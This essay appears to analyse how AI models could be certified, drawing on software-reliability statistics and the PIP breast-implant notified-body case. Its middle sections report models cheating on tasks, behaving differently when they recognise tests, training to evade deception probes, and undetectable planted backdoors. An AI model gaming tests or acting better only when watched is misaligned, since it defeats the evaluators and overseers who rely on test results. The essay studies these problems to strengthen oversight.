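An inspector can reject a bad weld because the drawing shows what the weld was for. A model has no such specification for its parts, though researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what a part does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that individual neurons, long considered too tangled to study one by one, can be described concisely and predictably. One example is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode. But even with a perfect description of every neuron, an inspector would know only what each one does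 and would have no standard for judging whether it should do that.

There is also no agreed pass mark. Suppose a deception probe gives Tarn 4.1 an average score of 0.3 over 10,000 answers. Nobody has the record of past failures that would show whether 0.3 is safe. A regulator could still choose a limit, but the developer might then train the model until its score fell below that limit. That could make the model more honest, or just move the signs of deception to where the probe doesn't detect them.

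Internal evidence comes closest to proving that a fault is absent when it shows that the model lacks the information the fault requires. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match. But a capable model will usually infer a user's politics from the conversation, and finding that information in its activations doesn't show that it adjusts its answers to match them.

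The researchers who develop these tools have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from focusing mainly on fully understanding how models work towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

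Lindsey also explains why internal access is increasingly needed. Auditors can often learn a good deal from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research (2026) adds that external evaluators need white-box access because models can increasingly tell tests from real use.

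The tools for examining a model's internals are still changing too quickly for a detailed standard. Anthropic had only recently introduced a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers when Ayonrinde and Lindsey published an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. The original had been averaging in very noisy data. A law requiring the first version would already have been out of date. It would be better to give assessors the access and let them choose the tools. They should confirm any internal reading by testing the model's behaviour or checking the training records, and no reading should be enough by itself to pass or fail a model.

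### Theft and trade secrets

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of models and their use as weapons among the risks. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its next token can help an evaluator work out the model's size and architecture. An evaluator with several clients might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

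Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is a fair answer to a company that calls auditors uniquely dangerous, but auditors add to the number of people with access, so the total risk still rises unless the company adds protection.

The assessor can work in a secure room on the company's premises, using the company's computers. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The room can protect the model's weights well because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so copying it would take more than five years if the room's connection allowed out one gigabyte per day. The same limit does not protect trade secrets, since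 a useful training method may fit on one page. The assessor also has to travel, may not be able to bring its own software, and works where the company can see who is there and for how long.

With **supervised remote access**, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the assessor sends programs to run there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access if the assessor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. They also describe a version in which the assessor first develops its tests on a mock model that it can fully access. Somebody has to check the results before the assessor receives them, because certain combinations of weights and activations would let the assessor reconstruct the weights. If Tarn took a day to approve each request and every request depended on the last result, 60 requests would take three times the Code's 20 business days. Tarn would also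 see what the assessor was looking for. A law should therefore set a deadline for approval and let someone outside the company settle disputes.

Attested computation can protect both the company's weights and the assessor's test questions. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The company supplies the encrypted weights, the assessor supplies the secret questions, and the enclave runs a program both have approved. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The company doesn't see the questions, and the assessor sees only the agreed results. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

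The assessor would also have to know in advance what to run. An enclave would work well for the fixed set of tests that Tarn must pass every three weeks, but poorly for investigating an unexpected result, which involves looking at some activations, forming an idea and trying something else. Travelling to a secure room is probably worthwhile for that kind of investigation.

Ordinary precautions would still be necessary. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's task requires, and records of who opened which files. These records can reveal secret tests to the company, so an independent security officer could keep them and give the company access only if there were signs of a leak.

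### Checking that customers get the same model

The assessment is wasted if the assessor examines one model and customers use another, which can happen without any dishonesty. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day pre-release evaluation that the tested version no longer represents the released one. Companies may also serve a compressed copy, with less precise weights, to save money. The copy's hash would differ from the one on the certificate even if its behaviour were almost the same. The certificate would have to list each approved copy, and the assessor would have to test each one at least briefly.

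Attestation could help the assessor check that a server is running the certified weights. When the server started, its processor would compute a hash of the loaded weights and sign it, and the assessor would compare the signed hash with the one in the certificate. The signed statement should also cover the filters, the system prompt and the connected tools.

A valid signature shows only what one server was running. A provider could keep a few certified servers for inspectors and send most customers to uncertified ones. To detect this, the assessor could collect answers through ordinary customer accounts and check whether the certified copy was likely to have produced them. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the model is different. But the certified copy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a long answer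 with many very low-probability tokens would be strong evidence of a different model.

Suppose the provider sends 5% of requests to an uncertified model. If the assessor checks 60 requests at random, and each check reliably identifies the model, the assessor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one request that went to the uncertified model. If the provider sends only 0.1% of requests there, the assessor would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Random checks would therefore be likely to detect a widespread substitution but could easily miss a special version that the provider supplies to a single customer. The assessor would need the provider's contracts and server records to find that version.

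## What a passed test does and does not show

When a model passes every test, the assessor can conclude that its failure rate is probably below a certain limit, provided people use the model much as the testers did. Readers of the certificate will usually also assume that the tests covered real use, that the safeguards can withstand determined attackers, that the testers brought out everything the model can do, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Each of these assumptions can be false for a general-purpose model, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't make them true.

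### How the number of tests limits the conclusion

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent, random draw from real use. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails often is unlikely to get through a long series. The assessor can therefore look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, and reject any higher rate as implausible:

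(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, which would still allow roughly 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 uses would still have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

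| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test a minute | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years | 1 |

The bound also assumes that the assessor reports every run. Suppose Tarn submits 17 versions in a year, and each one fails in 0.03% of uses. Each has a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one passes is 58%. If Tarn could publish that result without disclosing the other 16, the certificate would be very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

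### Why testing alone isn't enough for critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. US aviation guidance called for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

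An observer who has no earlier evidence about a program and watches it run without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

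Engineers have tried to get around this by fixing each fault as it appears and continuing to test, but the remaining faults are the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier hours without a failure don't simply count as evidence about the repaired program.

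A good track record is weaker evidence than one might expect. If all n products of a development method have been sound, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one is sound at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 17 sound versions of Tarn's model, that is 18/19, which leaves about a 5% chance that the next version is unsound. This limits how much assurance approval of a quality management system can give.

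Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every team's version to handle. Similarly, one disguised request can get past both a model's filters and its monitoring.

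The maker of a pressure cooker can test it at well above its working pressure and infer that it will survive normal cooking. Software engineers may have no equivalent test, because software usually fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than under excessive load.

Testing on this scale is more feasible for AI models than for aircraft, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. With 10,000 copies, the 3 billion tests in the table would take about seven months. Somebody would still have to judge 3 billion answers, though, and running the tests in parallel would not make the other assumptions any more reliable.

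### What critical industries do instead

The civil aviation certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. It relies instead on good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini think fall far short of the assurance needed. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

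Under the British nuclear industry's guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks. If a reactor needs more protection than that, its designers have to add a separate safety mechanism.

Designers can put safeguards outside an AI model. An insulin pump, for example, can have a simple limiter that caps the hourly dose whatever the model recommends. The notified body then has to show that the limiter works, which is much easier than showing that the model never recommends a lethal dose. Likewise, a coding agent can't delete a customer's live database if it doesn't have the password.

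A separate safety device, such as a relief valve, works badly as a model for controlling some of a general-purpose model's most important hazards. If the model explains how to make a weapon, the explanation itself is dangerous, and no mechanical device can block it. A filter could, but it would have to understand language, so it would probably be another model with its own failures.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

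Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on who uses it. Testers can predict failures in use only if their test cases are statistically representative of that use, and nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

A small gap in the tests can matter more than the 3/n bound. Suppose a medical adviser built on Tarn's model gives dangerous advice to 5% of patients with kidney disease, who make up 1% of its users. That is 500,000 failures in a billion uses. If the test set contains no kidney patients, 10,000 clean tests provide no evidence about these failures.

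Near-duplicate tests cause a similar problem. An assessor might write 100 questions and have a program rephrase each one 100 times, producing 10,000 tests. If the model's success depends only on the underlying question, these count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%, not 0.03%.

With a general-purpose model, the assessor must also decide which real uses to sample. It could divide the 10,000 tests equally among 50 kinds of use and report each separately, but each kind would then get only 200 tests and a bound of 1.5%. A single average would look better, but it would include results from uses such as school mathematics, which are of little help to a hospital.

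Existing tests of AI agents mostly use tidy tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones. It also explains that METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Even a 1% failure rate is hard to measure, and it is ten million times the one-in-a-billion rate that Littlewood and Strigini discuss.

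### Users who look for failures

The 3/n bound assumes that users encounter failures at random, but an attacker searches for them and builds on attempts that nearly worked. If one prompt in a billion gets Tarn's agent past its safeguards, ordinary customers will almost never come across it. But once an attacker finds and shares that prompt, the safeguards may fail every time someone uses it.

Applying the formula to the 300-hour hospital test would therefore be misleading. Dividing 3 by 300 gives at most one successful attack per 100 hours, but this would hold only for attackers with the same skills and information as the testers. Attackers will also have more time after release, since a thousand people who each spend three hours attacking the model will have put in ten times the testers' hours.

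In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This careful wording describes the result of a search, which could have missed such a jailbreak. To judge how reassuring the result is, readers would also need to know who searched and for how long.

The attacker could also be someone who helped train the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, for certain learning algorithms and under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a fault that nobody can detect, even with the model's weights and training data. This doesn't prove that anyone could do the same to a large language model, but it is a good reason never to certify that a model contains no planted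 faults. An assessor can more usefully check who was able to interfere with training.

### Showing that a model can't do something

In a test of a dangerous capability, the model passes by failing the task. If an agent fails a hacking task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

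Even that calculation applies only to the agent as tested. Better elicitation could raise its success rate, and there is no formula for how much. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from the software around the models, such as Claude Code and Codex, which METR's tests didn't include. If that is right, a model's low score could soon be out of date even if its weights don't change.

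The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) moved to a new version of its test suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

Tests measure capability especially poorly when a model can do nearly all the tasks in them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law had set a limit of 24 hours, this result couldn't have shown whether the model exceeded it.

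Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of writing the tasks.

METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement, such as designing an evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on such tasks than on coding, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.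 A certifier could measure a model's programming ability precisely and still know little about whether it can choose a good research direction.

Somebody also has to decide which score would be too high. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complains that nobody knows what number would have triggered that threshold. Experts estimated that work done with the model's help would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. If the limit isn't fixed before the test, people can easily decide afterwards that each small increase is still acceptable.

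### When the model recognises the test

Unlike an oven, a language model can often tell when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

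Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer material. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Question wordings that worked well with one model could be close to useless with another, so an assessor who asks every model the same question may underestimate how well some of them recognise tests.

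A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently because of it. Evidence that some do is growing, though it is still thin:

- In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was only one task, and the author calls the work very tentative.
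- Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

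A model might behave better during a test because it thinks someone is grading it, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In both cases the 3/n bound would hold only for the model's behavior in tests, not in real use, however many tests were run.

An assessor can partly measure how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test by running the same tasks with and without an obvious sign of one. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the clean results, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both versions. Checking the model's internal activity or building tests from real customers' work could help. After release, the assessor can also avoid the problem by counting failures in a random sample of real use. Some risks, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, are too serious to leave until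 then.

A notified body should be free to give no verdict when it considers its test results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator did not trust the results. The law should treat the lack of a verdict as a refusal of the certificate, because otherwise a provider would benefit from a model that is hard to test.

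### Wording an honest certificate

In a certificate, assessors should distinguish results that support an estimated failure rate from results that only describe a search for failures. They should also disclose what they took on trust. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had increased its confidence in its evaluation of GPT-5. Those answers are reasonable evidence, but readers should know that they came from the developer. If the evidence is ambiguous, assessors should state that too, as METR did when it reported that much of what it had seen at Anthropic had "multiple plausible interpretations".

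A certificate should be valid for only a short time, even if the model doesn't change. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. Attackers will be able to use newer models to look for weaknesses in the certified one. Assessors' opinions also change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents during its cybersecurity tests.

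For Tarn's coding agent, if everything went well, the strongest honest certificate might read:

> From 1 to 12 March 2027 we tested Tarn 4.1 as a coding agent, with the weights, filters, system prompt and tools listed in the annex. We gave it 10,000 tasks, chosen at random from those that customers had given the previous version in February and agreed to share. It never deleted data without permission, and we conclude with 95% confidence that it would do so in fewer than 3 in 10,000 tasks of this kind. This was our only run. Six specialists who knew how the safeguards worked spent 300 hours trying to make the agent attack a simulated hospital network, and failed. We do not infer a failure rate from this, and other attackers may succeed. In 1,000 further tasks, the agent cheated 5% of the time. When we told it that it was being tested, it cheated 4% of the time, a difference that could be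 due to chance. Our conclusions assume that it did not behave better because it recognised our tests, but we cannot rule out that it did. We did not test the agent's knowledge of biology or its use with other tools, and we cannot exclude faults that someone planted during training. We relied on Tarn's written statement that no customer receives a version with weaker filters. This certificate covers version 4.1 only. It expires on 12 June 2027, or as soon as Tarn changes anything in the annex or anyone gets the agent to attack a real or simulated network.

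## Responsibility for a wrong certificate: the record in medical devices

When a certified product injures someone, the victim can normally claim against the manufacturer, whatever the certificate said. The certifier's liability matters most when the manufacturer cannot pay. This happened with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, and since 2013 courts have disagreed about whether its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, should compensate the women who received the implants. Notified bodies don't certify general-purpose AI models, so any lessons for models are hypothetical.

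### The fraud at PIP

PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it filled its implants with a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. In October 2002, PIP began using an unapproved gel as well. The date comes from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

TÜV had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later. The design was acceptable on paper because it specified NuSil's gel, but PIP had already been using the other gel for more than a year.

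TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports 13 TÜV checks that found nothing wrong.

PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database to hide them, but it left the NuSil figures unchanged. Those figures showed that purchases of NuSil gel had collapsed from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of these implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, but they didn't compare how much gel PIP bought with how many implants it made.

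French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. The fraud involved nearly a million implants and about 400,000 women, 30,000 of them in France, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In 2013 a criminal court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other managers of fraud and deception, according to the French medicines regulator ANSM. Mas was sentenced to four years in prison.

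### What a notified body has to look for

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the device law of the time required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the Court considered protecting patients to be a purpose of the notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether patients could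 sue the body directly.

The ruling is partly circular. TÜV argued that it had no duty to compare PIP's purchases with its production unless something had already aroused suspicion, but the suspicious evidence was in the purchase records themselves. The French judges avoided this problem because auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit. The judges held that, since the auditors had looked at the purchasing records, they should have noticed that the gel was missing.

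TÜV replied that the comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate these implants from PIP's other products, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. That is a fair defence for missing a small discrepancy, but a much less convincing one when PIP bought no gel for a whole year. The judges also noted that TÜV could have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

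An assessor of AI models could make a similar comparison. Suppose Tarn bills its customers for 10 billion tokens in March, but its filter logs record only 9.2 billion. Unless cancelled bills or faulty logs explain the difference, 800 million tokens reached customers unfiltered. An assessor could also compare the computing power Tarn bought with the training runs it declared. Both comparisons use records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as getting paid, and that would be awkward to falsify consistently.

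### The courts' decisions

In November 2013 the Toulon court held TÜV liable and awarded more than 1,600 women €3,000 each in interim damages, The Independent reported. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it did so because the appeal judges had not considered whether PIP's accounts would have exposed the mismatch.

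A second group of claims went through the same courts. In 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €60 million, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) this time confirmed TÜV's liability, accepting 13,456 claims and rejecting 6,205 as inadmissible. Three months later, in the case that the Cour de cassation had sent back, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) made interim awards of €3,000 to €6,000.

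The first final awards came in February 2023, when 13 women received an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that average, all 13,456 accepted claims would total about €223 million.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been at fault but overturned most of the rest of the 2021 Aix judgment. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and they had themselves found that TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon, whose decision the parties could appeal. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists two later rulings by the Cour de cassation on the certifier's liability, in January and June 2024.

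TÜV Rheinland reports in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that more than 240 German decisions went in its favour and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. The same audits of the same factory therefore led to liability in France but not in Germany. Victims of a faulty certified AI model could likewise be compensated by the certifier in one country but not in another, unless EU law itself determined when the certifier must pay.

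The French courts also held TÜV's French sister company liable, although it was only a subcontractor on the audits. CMS points out in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that only the German company was a notified body. If a specialist evaluator such as METR tested models for a notified body, it could therefore face claims over a certificate it had no power to issue or refuse. It would want its own insurance, or a promise from the notified body to cover any damages.

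### A hip that didn't exist

PIP had deceived its notified body. In 2012 the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* investigated whether notified bodies would approve a device whose own documents showed it to be dangerous. Reporters posing as representatives of an invented company sought approval for an invented metal hip implant that resembled a model already recalled for harming patients. At least one notified body indicated that it was prepared to approve the implant, Deborah Cohen reported in the BMJ (*How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation*).

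The investigation can't show how many bodies would have done so, because the reporters didn't choose a random sample and a representative's willingness doesn't guarantee that the body would have signed a certificate. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body, because its certificate is valid across the EU. Suppose 50 bodies each had a 2% chance of approving a bad implant, independently of one another. A manufacturer that could try them all would have a 64% chance of finding one that approved it. The ban on lodging the same application with two bodies doesn't limit this search until the manufacturer has applied.

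Jean-Pierre Galland's *The Difficulties of Regulating Markets and Risks in Europe through Notified Bodies* (2013) treats these weaknesses as structural. The EU uses notified bodies both to open its internal market and to control risk. They vary in size and skill, compete for the manufacturers who pay them, and work under national authorities that don't all supervise them equally well. Experiments on auditor payment support his concern about competition. If Galland is right, replacing a careless auditor with a careful one would help only until the manufacturer took its business elsewhere.

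### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

*Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, an academic paper on the state's liability for medical devices, says the PIP scandal strengthened a widespread belief that the EU had to rewrite its device laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, directly addresses several of the failures.

Before a country can designate a notified body for medical devices, experts from the Commission and other member states examine the candidate together with the national authority. The EU introduced these joint assessments in 2013, under the previous medical device law. They make it harder for one lenient country to let a weak body certify devices for the whole EU market. The AI Act of 2024 does not require them for its own designations.

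The notified body must audit the manufacturer without warning at least once every five years, in addition to its annual audits, and must test samples. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought or produced matches the number of finished devices, a comparison TÜV didn't make.

For certain implants and other high-risk devices, an independent panel of experts can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The body may disagree with the panel but must fully justify its decision. A similar panel for AI models could help most where the tests are disputed, for example when it is unclear whether a model's score on a biology test indicates how much it would help real attackers.

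The rules on staff are also stricter. Notified bodies must have their own clinical experts and document the qualifications of everyone who assesses devices. An auditor generally may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so the reform leaves Galland's concern about competition largely unresolved.

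It is hard to tell whether the reforms made patients safer. The number of notified bodies for devices fell sharply after the tougher checks began, which suggests that some weak ones left, though others may have left because of the cost. The French medical journal Prescrire expected the stronger powers to take several years to work. The long transition also makes it hard to compare the old and new systems, because manufacturers can keep selling many older devices under old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028. The EU had to extend these deadlines because certification was too slow, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation. An AI law that copied the reforms would probably cause similar problems.

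### The best case for the system

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland calls itself a victim of the fraud, and French criminal courts agreed. It argues that the law required it to verify PIP's procedures, not test finished implants. Few inspection systems can reliably catch a company whose staff hide the evidence before every visit.

Public authorities had also relied on PIP's documents. France suspended PIP's silicone implants in December 2000, then lifted the suspension four months later after examining papers from the company. A public regulator might therefore have missed the later fraud too, although a surprise inspection by a public authority eventually ended it. American regulators had refused to authorise the implants in May 2000, but TÜV says nobody told it.

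Most of a notified body's useful work is also invisible. If it finds a weak weld in a pacemaker case and the manufacturer corrects it, no patient is injured and no newspaper reports it. The number of scandals is therefore a poor measure of how many injuries the system prevents. Independent bodies also employ specialists whom 27 national authorities would struggle to hire separately. Yeo (2015), in *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*, expected the affair to leave notified bodies stronger. The 2017 reforms partly support this prediction, though Yeo was writing just after an appeal court had cleared TÜV in a judgment that was later overturned.

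These are good reasons to keep notified bodies for devices, but weaker reasons to extend the system to AI models, because much of the system's success in handling ordinary mistakes depends on features of devices that models lack.

### Devices and models compared

| Feature | A medical implant | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | The manufacturer states the purpose and the intended patients | The provider may state no specific purpose, and customers add their own |
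| Physical sample | A laboratory can cut open an implant and analyse its contents | An assessor can test an exact copy, but reading its weights explains little |
| Accepted standards | Established tests for strength, wear and harm to tissue | No harmonised standard, and methods are in dispute |
| Incident data | Reports from hospitals and patient registries, often incomplete | A short record, with causes that are often hard to trace |
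| Possibility of recall | Sales can stop, and surgeons can remove many implants at some risk | A provider can switch off a hosted model, but can't recall published weights |
| Number of manufacturers | Thousands of device companies | A handful at the frontier |
| Speed of change | A design may stay the same for years | New versions can appear within weeks |

AI models are easier to oversee than breast implants in some respects. PIP's implants varied, so analysing one from a good batch could have given false reassurance, whereas every copy of a set of weights is identical. Switching off a hosted model is also far quicker than surgically removing implants from 400,000 women. There are only a few leading providers, so an authority can get to know each of them well.

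Incident data would be less helpful than the table might suggest, even for devices. TÜV argued that PIP's reported rupture rate stayed at about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers', and rose only at the end of 2009. DW reported in 2021 that PIP's implants ruptured at twice the rate of others. If both are right, the incident data gave little warning during the first five years of the fraud.

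### When nobody can recall the weights

A notified body can suspend the certificate of a hosted model, and the provider can then stop serving it. Once a provider has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and nobody has a complete list of who does. Withdrawing the certificate could stop law-abiding companies from selling products based on it, but an attacker would keep using the model. The Commission's power to order a recall has the same practical limit.

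A certificate for published weights would have to be based on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further for dangerous tasks. A three-month expiry date makes sense for a hosted agent, but expiry does not affect copies of a model already on other people's computers.

One option is a staged release, in which Tarn would host a model for six months before publishing the weights. This would give the assessor time to study incidents and Tarn time to correct faults, but it would be slow by the industry's standards. It would also miss some dangers, because customers of a hosted model can't retrain it as freely as someone who has the weights. Publishing the weights has one safety advantage, which is that any researcher can examine the model and may expose a mistaken certificate, though by then it may be too late to do anything except warn people.

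### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a notified body certifies Tarn's coding agent, and criminals use the agent to shut down a hospital for a week. A patient is injured because surgeons can't see her scans. Tarn goes bankrupt, and the patient and the hospital sue the notified body.

Outsiders harmed by a model would first need a law that protects them. In *Schmitt*, the Court considered patients who had received the device. The injured patient in this example has probably never heard of Tarn. A law for AI models should state whether the certifier's duty extends to such outsiders and whether they can sue under it.

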